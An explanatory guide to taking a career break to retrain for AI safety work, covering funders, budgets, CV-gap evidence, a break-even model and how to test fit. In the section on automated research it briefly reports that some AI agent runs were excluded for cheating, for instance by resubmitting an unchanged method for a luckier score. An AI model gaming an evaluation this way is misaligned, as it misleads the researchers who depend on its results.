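# Taking a career break to study and test your fit for AI safety work

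## What a transition break is and who funds one

A transition break is a planned absence of some months from paid work to study a new field and try it out. Since at least 2018, funders have paid for such breaks to help people move into AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The breaks are meant for people who already have a profession, such as software engineers or physicists with new doctorates, and who cannot easily learn a second one in the evenings.

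A break usually lasts three to twelve months, since much shorter study fits around a job and much longer study is usually a degree. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its programme description, *Career development and transition funding*, gives examples such as a software engineer who wants three months to earn certificates in information security, a former senior machine-learning engineer who takes six months to study AI risk and look into career options, and a professor who takes a one-year sabbatical.

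### Leave, savings or a grant

The safest form of break is unpaid leave with a job to return to. *The Impact Case for Taking a Break from Your Non-EA Job* ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible) counts as leave anything that frees up significant time from the day job, including secondments and educational leave. It lists the consultancy Bain, the accountancy firm PwC and the UK civil service as examples of employers with a formal scheme. An employee whose firm has no such scheme can still ask for leave, and someone who plans to resign anyway loses little by asking first. *How to make your career plan*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also illustrates the value of being able to return, using the example of Bill Gates. He negotiated a year's leave from Harvard and could have gone back, although people remember him as a bold dropout.

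People who can't get leave usually resign and live on savings. How long they can stay away then depends on their runway, the number of months they can live without pay. In 80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015), $10,000 of savings gives ten months of runway at $1,000 a month, or twenty if moving in with family halves the spending. The break has to be shorter than the runway, because finding a job afterwards also takes time. A hypothetical engineer in the same article wants a year to test a startup idea, so she sets aside fifteen months of savings, including three for the job search, and keeps another three months in reserve. If the job search takes three months, as she assumes, six months of savings pay for a break of about three months and leave nothing for emergencies.

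*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* analyses an unpaid sabbatical as a gamble, using the invented example of Alice, a senior software engineer who has six months for the break. The opportunity cost is what she gives up by taking it, mainly pay and progression in her old career. Whether the gamble is a good one depends on how likely each job application is to succeed. The break-even probability is the chance of an offer per application at which the expected gain from the break equals its cost. If Alice's real chance is lower, she should expect to lose by taking the break.

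A transition grant is money that a funder gives to an individual to cover living and study costs during the break. It replaces some or all of the lost pay but doesn't make up for lost career progression, and the recipient usually has to report to somebody.

### Study and trial in the same months

People take these breaks to upskill and to test their fit. Upskilling is study and practice meant to bring them to the level that a role or training programme requires. A fit test is a trial of real work to find out whether they are good at it and want to continue. Both can add to career capital, the skills, reputation, contacts and credentials that help a person get later jobs.

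Studying and testing your fit compete for the same weeks. Take another of Coefficient Giving's examples, a recent physics PhD who has six months for a self-guided machine-learning curriculum and some projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. If she spends five of those months on the curriculum, she will be better prepared for a job but will have little idea whether she can do research, because exercises with known answers are a poor test of that. If she starts a project in the second week, she will find out early what the work is like day to day, but a bad result will be hard to interpret, since she may lack talent for the work or may just not have learned the tools yet. *AI safety technical research*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, leans towards advising beginners to practise for some time before switching to something else, because enjoyment can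 follow expertise.

The trial may also give only a rough measure of fit. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as how well someone can expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field, if they work at it, and reports that employers predict this badly. In a meta-analysis covering a century of studies, short graded work samples correlated 0.33 with later job performance, and the best method, the structured interview, reached 0.42. Squaring these correlations shows that the two methods account for roughly 11% and 18% of the variation in performance between people. A person should learn more from several months of real work than from an afternoon's work sample, though how much more is a guess.

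One safeguard against drifting into further study is to set a stop date in advance. The person returns to the job market on that date unless stated evidence has appeared. 80,000 Hours suggests something similar for academics, who might commit to reconsidering their career if they have not published a given number of papers by a given date.

### How the advice took shape

Career breaks of this kind are older than most of the programmes that now fund them. By 2015, 80,000 Hours knew of a software engineer who had moved into academic AI research by taking a year off to read up on the area. Funding came a little later, when Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, to give stipends, structure and guidance to programmers and other technical people considering a career change. MIRI expected each of them to need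 three to six months, and thought that stipends would make it easier to leave a job. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018), the partner foundation's record of the grant, dates the award to June 2018. Even if the whole sum had gone to stipends of, say, $5,000 a month, it would have covered only five to ten people.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017, worked on a larger scale and let anyone apply without an introduction. Its payout report *April 2023*, by fund managers Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), covers 327 grants made between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $12.16 million in total. The average was about $37,000, but the grants funded all kinds of projects, not only transition breaks. The fund's acceptance rate, which takes into account applications rejected without a full review, was 37.4%.

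The LTFF also had a norm of paying new and unproven grantees about 70% of what its managers thought they would earn in industry, so an engineer with a market salary of $150,000 would have received about $52,500 for six months. A commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the forum version of the report, asked why the fund didn't base grants on academic pay, since most individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research. The reply was that much of professors' compensation is prestige and tenure, while a fund can offer only money. The norm no longer applies, but it explains some of the figures in older advice.

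As of 2026, the 80,000 Hours guide recommends that career changers start with a few hours of reading, then talk to people in the field, then do a project of one to four weeks, and only then consider a commitment of two to 24 months. The steps before that commitment add up to perhaps a month of work, much of which a person can do while employed. The guide's examples of the longer commitment are a work placement, an internship and graduate study, all of which normally come with a supervisor or teacher. It does not list months of solitary study, and the review of technical research warns that learning independently is "fairly tough for many" because it offers so much less structure and mentorship. 80,000 Hours' *Why you might consider switching careers* adds that people should switch only with backup options and enough money to get through an uncertain period.

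80,000 Hours gives different estimates of how long a switch takes, and much of the difference is because the estimates are for different jobs. Its planning guide says an older person who wants to change track might explore for one to two years. The technical review says exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes moved in less than a year, while others may need several years to build the skills. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, an interview recorded in May 2026, the organisation's cofounder says people can get into some roles in a couple of months with no background in AI. Todd is speaking of operations, communications and policy, where experience from another industry carries over, while the longer figures in the review are for research.

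Todd also sees a reason for haste in forecasts that AI research could soon be automated. Forecasters he trusts told him there was about a 10% chance that AI systems would begin automating AI research within 2026, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. If these forecasts are roughly right, a year of preparation uses up much of the time in which it could matter. This favors short breaks and early applications, but it doesn't justify skipping the preparation.

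### Coefficient Giving and BlueDot

Two funders now run standing programmes for individuals who want to change careers. Nearly all the public information about these programmes comes from the funders, so it describes the rules reliably but is weak evidence of results.

Coefficient Giving has the wider programme. It is open to people at any career stage and in any country, and it pays for degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and "exploration periods". Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and, where relevant, transcripts. The funder aims to review proposals within six weeks but does not promise to, and it may move faster for someone who needs an answer sooner. It accepts that a plan may be unlikely to work out, but it wants to see that the applicant has thought critically about which careers the plan might open up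 and how those careers would reduce catastrophic risks.

Coefficient Giving also considers a grant's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference the grant would make compared with what would have happened without it. It wants to fund people who cannot find enough money elsewhere, or whose other money comes with serious restrictions, and it may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support. The published criteria do not cover how personal savings count. Grantees must report any other income they receive during the grant period, including pay and fellowships, and the funder may then change the amount or length of the grant.

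Open Philanthropy reported recommending $6,725,013 under this heading from 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year. The programme description profiles four past recipients, all of whom went on to work in or near the field. The funder chose whom to profile, so these four cases don't show how often a grant leads to a job.

BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that also teaches courses on AI safety, is quicker and stricter. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, the grants range from $20,000 to $200,000, the application form takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. By November 2026, BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. Anyone who needs less than $20,000 can apply for one of its Rapid Grants, which may also cover living costs.

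In return, BlueDot asks for a full-time commitment, and people who keep even a part-time job do not qualify. Grantees send brief weekly updates on what they produced and how their thinking changed, check in regularly with a member of staff, and write a report at the end. If they find a full-time role partway through, they return whatever money is left. This seems sensible because it lets grantees take a good job early without feeling that the plan has failed, but it also means they can't count the full grant as savings. BlueDot generally does not pay for master's degrees or PhDs. It also cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia, which rules out many engineers.

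The two funders also differ on how much difference their money must make. Applicants can qualify at BlueDot even if they could make the move without its help, as long as the money would let them start sooner, work full-time or attempt something more ambitious. But BlueDot wants evidence that they are already making the move, such as recent research, writing or technical work. A person with some savings and a published project probably has a better chance at BlueDot. Coefficient Giving is the more natural choice for someone with a strong record in another field, no AI safety work yet and a degree in mind.

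In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that for "the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot but still make the final decision on its own grants. The notice was still up in July. BlueDot's November terms describe only its own process, so the joint evaluation has probably ended, and it is safest to treat the two as separate applications. Anyone applying to both can ask whether the funders still share assessments.

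### After the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager gave several reasons, and lack of money was not one of them. Few other funders made grants in AI safety in 2017, but several now run large programmes, including some for career transitions. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Another reason was legal friction, because the fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, for which unusual grants involved disproportionate time and risk. The manager's first example of such grants is those made to individuals rather than organisations.

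About a quarter of the remaining balance, or $0.9 million, went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The other $2.8 million or so is for existing applicants and other projects like those the LTFF used to support, with much of it going through a new platform, Lightcone Commons.

Individuals may apply to the Transformative AI Fund at any time. EA Funds, which runs it, argues in the launch announcement that the field already has plenty of support for developing people, including upskilling grants, and much less for starting organisations. Grants will typically be below $150,000. The fund promises no response time yet and warns that the first months will be slow. It was still raising money at launch. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for about 23 grants at the LTFF's historical average, and people launching new projects will want most of them. Although the fund is nominally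 the LTFF's successor, it does little to replace it for someone who only wants to study for six months.

Lightcone Commons is a platform where several donors give money together. Evaluators rank the applications by priority, each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how much, and donors who want to fund the same project split the cost. According to the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, the first round was about $20 million, and the organisers hoped to hold another every three months. Any nonprofit, company or individual may apply, according to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* by the blogger thezvi, an evaluator in that round. The organisers have imported almost all LTFF applications whose applicants gave permission, so small requests from individuals are familiar there, though they are ranked together with requests from whole organisations.

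| Route | Amount | Speed | Conditions | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid leave | None; living costs come from savings | Depends on the employer | Return on the agreed date | Employees who want their old job as a fallback |
| Resignation on savings | Own runway | Immediate | None | People with a year or more of runway |
| Coefficient Giving | Set from the applicant's budget | Six-week target | Money must make a difference; report other income | Career changers of many kinds, including those who need a degree |
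| BlueDot | $20,000–$200,000; Rapid Grants for less | About two weeks | Full-time; weekly updates; return unspent money; 23 places excluded | People with recent work to show |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically under $150,000 | No promise yet | Work must concern transformative AI | Individuals starting a project |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million in the first round, shared | Rounds roughly every three months | Ranking alongside organisations | Ambitious projects, less so plain study |

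An employee can combine some of these routes by asking for leave and applying for a grant in the same week. At the published decision times, they would often have an answer before having to resign. BlueDot does not mention leave in its terms. Someone on full unpaid leave seems to meet its full-time rule, but it is worth checking with BlueDot before signing.

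## Deciding whether to leave paid work

Someone who can arrange leave, savings or a grant still has to decide whether the break is worth taking. The financial cost is the easiest part of that decision to estimate. Here is an illustrative budget for a single engineer in the United States who wants six months off.

| Item | Living on savings | Living on a grant taxed at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs, six months at $3,500 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
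| Health cover, six months at $600 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Courses, computing and travel | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Tax on the grant | None | $6,900 |
| Reserve for a three-month job search | $12,300 | $12,300 |
| Total | $39,900 | $46,800 |

The tax line is easy to miss. If her country taxes the grant as income, she has to ask for $34,500 to have $27,600 to spend during the break, so the rules are worth checking before she writes the grant budget. Health cover costs most where employers normally provide it, and may cost almost nothing in a country with a public health service. The reserve for the job search will probably have to come from savings, since a transition grant is meant for the break itself.

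This budget shows whether she can afford the break, but it doesn't measure what the break costs her. The cost is her lost take-home pay, perhaps $105,000 a year on a salary of $150,000, plus the study costs and any promotion she misses. Adding living costs such as rent would count the same money twice, because she would have paid them out of her salary anyway.

### How employers treat the gap

The break also leaves a gap in her CV, and if employers dislike gaps, she loses career capital just when she may need to find a job. Economists test whether employers dislike gaps by sending them fictitious CVs with gaps of different lengths and counting the callbacks (replies showing interest).

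Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent about 12,000 résumés to about 3,000 real vacancies in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. They randomly varied the time out of work from one to 36 months. The callback rate fell from roughly 7% after one month to 4% after eight, and then levelled off. If the same pattern held for engineers, a six-month break would already cause most of the drop in callbacks. But the vacancies were in sales, customer service and office work, and the applicants were all young.

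Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016), in *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications*, found no relationship between callbacks and time out of work. Their invented applicants were experienced women with degrees who wanted administrative jobs. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, ran a new experiment with applicants from their early twenties to about sixty, and found no difference between gaps of up to 24 weeks at any age. Age therefore did not explain why Kroft and his coauthors had found a steep early fall in callbacks, and the 2018 team could not reconcile the results. Callbacks were lower after longer gaps, at 9.1% after 52 weeks compared with 11.6% after 24. Applicants who held an interim job also got fewer callbacks than unemployed ones, so someone whose break fails has little reason to rush into a stopgap job just to help their CV.

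The best single guide is probably the meta-analysis *Unemployment, Inactivity, and Hiring Chances* (D'hert, Baert and Lippens, 2024), which pools experiments with nearly 67,000 fictitious applicants in seven countries. Gaps of up to six months slightly improved an applicant's chances, probably because the person could start at once, and a clear penalty appeared only after about twelve months. The gap includes the job search, so a six-month break followed by a three-month search counts as nine months, and a person who starts applying after a full year off has already reached twelve.

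These experiments concern unemployment, and the meta-analysis leaves out full-time students. The closest evidence on a break spent studying comes from *Not a Lucky Break?* (D'hert, Lippens and Baert, 2024), in which 163 recruiters in Flanders rated invented applicants for eight jobs, including computer programmer. The recruiters rated applicants who had spent the gap in education or training about 15 percentage points more likely to get an interview than unemployed applicants. For applicants in general, each extra month out of work lowered that likelihood by about half a point, but longer training breaks did not lower it. The survey included no employed applicants, so a training break may still be worse than no break. Recruiters may also be less impressed by months of private reading than by a course or a published project.

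An engineer cannot tell from any of this how many software jobs will be open when she wants to return. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post from about the end of 2023, Prometheus describes leaving a cybersecurity job on an LTFF grant and then fearing that further progress in AI would permanently eliminate such jobs. Employers seem to hold gaps against applicants less when jobs are scarce, because they blame the economy instead, according to the summary of the published meta-analysis in Ghent University's *Unemployment, inactivity, and hiring chances* (2026). That helps her little if there are few vacancies. Before resigning, she can count this month's vacancies for jobs like her present one and ask her manager whether the firm would take her back.

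### MacKinlay's break-even calculation

Dan MacKinlay sets costs like these against the possible gain in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025), the post that introduced Alice, the software engineer with six months for a break. His calculation needs five numbers:

- r, the number of applications she can make in a year
- p, the chance that any one application leads to an offer
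- G, the yearly gain from having the new job instead of the old one
- c, the yearly cost of being on the break
- d, the discount rate, which measures how much less she values a gain for each year she has to wait for it

If she gets the job, she gains G every year from then on. Discounted at rate d, that stream is worth G/d on the day she starts. While she is searching, offers arrive at an expected rate of r × p a year, so her expected gain builds up at r × p × G/d a year while her costs build up at c. The break pays if

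r × p × G / d > c

and the break-even probability is the value of p that makes the two sides equal:

p = c × d / (r × G)

The formula does not include the length of the break. A longer break makes a good gamble better and a bad one worse, but it doesn't change whether the gamble is a good one.

As an example, with numbers that are not MacKinlay's, let c be $100,000, r be 20, d be 0.25 and G be $50,000. Each application then costs $5,000 of time on the break, and success is worth $200,000, so she breaks even at p = 2.5%. If she makes ten applications in six months, each with that chance of success, she has a 22% chance of at least one offer, so the break can be a fair bet even though it will probably fail.

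| Case | Break-even p | Applications in six months | Chance of any offer at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5% | 10 | 22% |
| A grant cuts c to $30,000 | 0.75% | 10 | 7% |
| G is only $25,000 | 5% | 10 | 40% |
| Only 10 suitable vacancies a year | 5% | 5 | 23% |

If she spends the first three months studying, she has time for only five applications, and at p = 2.5% her chance of an offer drops to 12%. To break even over the whole six months, she now needs p to be a little over 5%, so the study has to roughly double her chance per application. That seems plausible for someone who lacks a skill that every advertised job requires, and much less so for an experienced engineer whose skills already match the vacancies.

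### How far to trust the answer

G is the least certain input, because it includes the dollar value she puts on her own impact. If the new job pays $60,000 less than the old one, a G of $50,000 means she values the good she would do at $110,000 a year. If she values it at $80,000, G falls to $20,000 and the break-even probability rises to 6.25%. If she values it at $60,000 or less, she gains nothing by getting the job, and no success rate would justify the break. Two engineers with the same savings and the same odds can therefore both reason correctly and reach opposite answers, because they value their impact differently.

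The discount rate is also partly a matter of opinion. A rate of 0.25 corresponds to a horizon of about four years. Someone who expects AI systems to take over most AI safety work within two years might use 0.5, which would double the break-even probability.

MacKinlay treats applications as independent and warns that this is optimistic, since a person who doesn't suit one job is less likely to suit the next. If a quarter of applicants have a 10% chance at every job and the rest have none, the average is still 2.5%, but the chance of any offer from ten applications falls from 22% to 16%. Each rejection also makes it less likely that she is in the quarter with a chance. After five rejections, that probability is about 16%, her expected chance on the next application is 1.6%, and continuing is no longer worth the cost. This is a good reason to set a stop date before the break begins.

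He also assumes that someone whose break fails can go straight back to their old job, and admits this is optimistic. In the example, a three-month search for a new job would raise the break-even probability from 2.5% to about 3.5%. If the new job also paid $20,000 less for two years, the probability would rise to about 5%. Unpaid leave removes most of this risk, so it can be worth more to her than a small grant.

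The formula also leaves out anything she learns on a failed break that may be useful in her old profession, which would favor taking the break. But it gives a dollar lost the same weight as a dollar gained, and a person with children or little savings should want better odds than the formula implies.

### Estimating the chance of an offer

The hardest number to find is p. MacKinlay asks employers to publish how many people apply, get interviews and receive offers, because without those figures applicants are mostly guessing. The public evidence suggests stiff competition. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that applications to MATS, a training programme that matches early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. It says admission is now nearly as competitive as at Harvard, which admits about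 4% of applicants. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* says organisations can appoint the top 1% of applicants, but that is only an impression.

Prometheus reports that rejection emails from AI safety organisations usually mention 400 to 700 applications per job, and calculates the chance of acceptance as 0.25% at best. This is the correct average for a job with 400 applications, but a poor estimate for any particular person. If only 40 of the 400 applicants have the required skills and the employer chooses among them, each of the 40 has a 2.5% chance on average, which is the break-even point in the example above, and the other 360 have practically none. The same people also apply for many jobs, so ten vacancies with 400 applications each might attract only 800 different people, of whom ten would get a job.

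So she needs to know which group she is in, and how far her applications get is better evidence of that than the number of applicants. Prometheus sometimes reached the final interviews at large AI labs, which hardly anyone with a 0.25% chance per application would do repeatedly. Someone who fails the first screening ten times should assume her chance is well below average. She can get some of this evidence by sending a few applications before she gives up her salary.

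### What the field gains

The calculation so far covers one person's gain, but MacKinlay also asks what happens if many people follow the same rule. In this part of his model, the number of jobs is fixed and employers always pick the best applicants. If Alice gets a job, someone else does not, so her counterfactual impact is only the difference between her work and what that person would have done.

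That difference depends on how unequal people's abilities are. In a light-tailed distribution, hardly anyone is far better than the rest, so the runner-up is nearly as good as the person hired. MacKinlay uses the exponential distribution for this case. With N applicants for K jobs, one more applicant adds K/N times the average applicant's impact to the field's total, and has a K/N chance of getting a job. Dividing the first by the second gives the expected difference a successful applicant makes, which equals the average applicant's impact however crowded the field becomes. In his example, this is too little to make up for Alice's pay cut and lost donations, which total $78,000 a year.

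If people's contributions follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a few people achieve many times what the others do. A successful applicant's expected contribution then grows with the number of applicants, because someone who beats a large crowd is more likely to be one of those few. The field can gain even if thousands of people try and fail, as long as a handful of these exceptional people get in. This is the best reply to the complaint that career advice encourages too many people to try. The argument depends on employers recognising such people, which MacKinlay assumes they do perfectly. Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is. Employers could get some idea by checking whether their hires have improved as their applicant pools have grown.

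MacKinlay argues that too many people will apply even with heavy tails. Alice gains from sending another application as long as it adds an expected $690 a year to her gains. By his account, the field benefits from another applicant only if that person adds at least $18,000 a year, the amount Alice normally donates and would stop giving during her break. In one of his heavy-tailed scenarios, the best number of applicants is about 11,600, but people keep joining until there are more than 178,000.

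The $690 figure is for a single application and the $18,000 figure is for a whole year without donations, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. A six-month attempt costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000 in lost donations, so she already has good reason to be careful. His point about displacement is stronger. If someone almost as good would have taken the job, an applicant who counts its full value as her own contribution will overestimate G and accept odds that are too low.

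MacKinlay concludes that a mid-career professional like Alice should donate instead unless she has strong evidence that the tail is very heavy and that she is in it. This seems too strict as a general rule. Someone who doesn't donate takes no donations away from the field by leaving her job. A commenter on MacKinlay's post said he gave only to animal welfare, so AI safety would lose nothing if his donations stopped. The LTFF did not close for lack of money, which is some evidence that another $25,000 is not what the field needs most. The number of jobs can also grow, since people start new organisations. Some applicants are also much harder to replace than others. One reply to Prometheus recommended security work to keep AI models from being stolen, because the field seemed to lack people who knew cybersecurity and cared about AI risk. If a security engineer doesn't apply for such a job,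 the next-best candidate may be much weaker.

### When a funder refuses a grant

MacKinlay advises people not to quit their jobs if they don't get a career transition grant from Coefficient Giving. He regards applying as a low-effort test, because a grant lowers the cost of the break and a refusal is evidence that the applicant's chances are worse than they thought.

The strength of that evidence depends on how well the funder can pick out people who will succeed. Suppose that 30% of applicants would make a successful move, and that the funder approves half of those and a fifth of the others. A refusal should then lower an applicant's estimate of their chance of success from 30% to 21%, and an award should raise it to 52%. Real selection could easily be less accurate, given how little Coefficient Giving asks applicants to write. A funder may also turn people down for reasons unrelated to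 ability, such as where they live or what other support they have.

A refusal matters more for its effect on her costs. In the example, the grant would have reduced the break-even probability from 2.5% to 0.75%. If she puts her chance per application at 1.5%, the break is worth taking only with the grant, even if the refusal has taught her nothing about herself. MacKinlay's advice is right for her. Someone with a year's savings who puts her chance at 5%, based on several final-round interviews, could reasonably go ahead after one unexplained refusal. She should reconsider if a second funder refuses, or if the first explains that her work isn't yet good enough.

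## Planning and running the months

The cheapest way for an engineer to improve her estimate of her chances is to try the work while she still has a salary.

### Before leaving the job

A weekend is enough for a first trial. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability research, asked people who wanted him as a mentor to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned (*Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, 2025). Anyone can do the same exercise without applying. In his guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Nanda says he expects a weekend like this to teach newcomers more about whether they want to do the work than a lot of reading would.

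If the weekend goes well, the next step is a part-time programme. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course, taken over six days or six weeks. In the six-week version, participants read and write for two to three hours a week, then spend two hours in discussion with about eight peers and an expert. The follow-up, *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, is also free and takes 25 hours, with a one-hour group check-in each week and a published write-up at the end. At five hours a week, she could finish both in eleven weeks, working in the evenings.

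SPAR, a remote research programme, offers a longer trial. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants work with a mentor for three months at 5 to 20 hours a week and need no research experience. At ten hours a week, that is about 130 hours in total, or more than three weeks of full-time work. Places can be hard to get, since one project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends applying to less popular projects that need skills the applicant already has.

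After the trial she can write a plan of one or two pages. BlueDot's published prompts for grant proposals also work as a template, covering how she would spend the time, where she thinks she could contribute, what she is most uncertain about and how the break would settle it. BlueDot wants to see conversations, short projects and applications, not "six months alone with a laptop". She should then ask someone in the field what is most likely to go wrong. MATS, the mentoring programme, lists several organisations that offer free advice calls, including Successif, which helps professionals move into work on AI risk. An adviser can point out routes she has missed, but someone who does the job is more likely to notice that her projects are out of date.

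Once the plan is corrected, she applies for a grant, a few jobs and perhaps a fellowship before she resigns. Fellowships have especially long lead times. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 programme on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts on 19 January. Someone who resigned on the closing date would have used more than four months of a six-month break before the first day. A place would be a good substitute for a grant, since MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks and covers housing and meals. However, it accepts only 4–7% of applicants.

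She should ask for unpaid leave once she knows roughly when she wants to go, and resign only if her employer refuses and she has the money in place.

### Choosing one target role

A person preparing for "AI safety" in general can't tell when she has studied enough. She can instead choose one role, collect four or five current vacancies for it and list the requirements that recur. She then notes what she could show an employer today for each requirement. The gaps she could fill with a few weeks of work become her projects. If a common requirement would take years to meet, she needs to choose a different role.

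Public statements from employers help a little with the choice. Respondents to the survey in 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* strongly advised candidates to publish their work, because employers need to know that they can do the job and are proactive, energetic and reasonable. The version on the organisation's own site, *Survey results* (2025), lists potential chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to find. This is useful to people who already have such experience, but it doesn't show that an engineer could acquire it in six months.

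Research is the most crowded route. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, and says many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS says its strongest candidates have a clear commitment to its mission, a record of research or competence relevant to the mentor's area, and credible references. It also welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential, but doesn't say how it weighs these qualities against one another.

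A software engineer can sensibly start by building evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. Much of this work is ordinary engineering, so she has an advantage. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* says that the leading labs fill implementation jobs largely from their own staff, but may consider outsiders with specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, for safety research.

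### What to learn when models write the code

AI models now write most of the code at the leading labs, so spending months memorizing a library is less useful to an engineer than it used to be. The same forum post reports that teams are moving to AI agents that implement whole features, and that senior engineers use them far more effectively than junior ones. Years of experience reading other people's code and noticing what will break are still useful.

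Agents can also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also contributed 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

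The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' scores is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, a newcomer who plans to spend six months improving scores on established benchmarks would be doing work that agents already do cheaply. People still chose the benchmarks, and that choice had a large effect, because when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a luckier score. A newcomer would do better to practise designing tests that are hard to game and noticing when a good result is false.

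Models are weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models picked the same AI safety proposal from a pair as experienced researchers did. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig, Joren and Benton think future models could close the gap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models often found the topics a field was working on but rarely the concrete approaches it took.

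She need not spend her break acquiring research judgement. Nanda advises beginners to set it aside at first because it develops slowly, and to borrow a problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper. Experts also agree with each other less than the 77% suggests. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed only about 53% of the time, and the final benchmark kept only clear-cut cases. If one researcher dislikes her project idea, she should ask another.

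In six months she can realistically learn how language models are trained, how to design an experiment with a proper comparison, how to check code that an agent wrote, and how to explain a result briefly. She also needs to be able to program without help, because MATS still sets a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for its empirical track. A few weeks' practice before the test is probably enough for an experienced engineer.

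### What tests fit

Finishing a course shows that a person can keep to a schedule, but a researcher also has to choose her own questions, put them in order and make sure they have answers. In a course, someone else has already done this.

Selection data from MATS support this view. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines whether any mentor shortlisted each of about 2,200 applicants. The number of kinds of AI safety activity they reported, such as courses and research programmes, hardly predicted this. A shortlisted applicant had a higher count than one who wasn't shortlisted about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The analysis recommends asking applicants what they built, published or contributed instead. Courses may still teach people useful things, but having taken more of them is poor evidence of ability.

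A better test is a small project with an uncertain answer. An engineer could reproduce a published evaluation and check whether the result holds when the tasks are reworded. Someone interested in policy could write a four-page memo on one provision of an AI law and send it to a person who works on that law. Before writing it, they could take BlueDot Impact's 25-hour course on AI governance.

A finished project is weak evidence of a person's fit if an AI agent wrote the code and drafted the conclusions. She can keep the test informative by choosing the question herself, writing down what she expects before each experiment, and explaining surprising results to another person without notes. Programmes care about this too. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI on an exercise scored about as well on average as the top group, but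 mentors ranked only three of them, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top group.

Outside feedback should come from people who have no reason to be kind. Asking them "Would you use this?" and "What would you check first?" gets more informative answers than asking "What do you think?"

She also has to notice whether she wants to do another project. The best time to check is after the second, since the first will frustrate anyone still learning the tools. It is a good sign if she has questions she wants to pursue without being told to. If she is relieved to be finished and keeps signing up for more courses, she probably likes learning about the field more than working in it.

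A rejection from a competitive programme is much weaker evidence. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows in three cohorts. These figures cover only people who got in, which makes applications look less informative than they are. MATS (2026) nevertheless concludes from the wider data that selection is "fundamentally noisy" and encourages people to reapply.

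### Alone or with others

Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. Someone studying alone can start at any time and go at their own pace. Their work is also a clearer test of fit, because nobody else could have done the difficult part.

A person working alone can spend a month on an idea that an experienced researcher would have rejected in ten minutes. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made to the people he supervised, and he particularly values a mentor's pressure to drop a failing direction. Working with others also produces references. In the MATS data, references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference.

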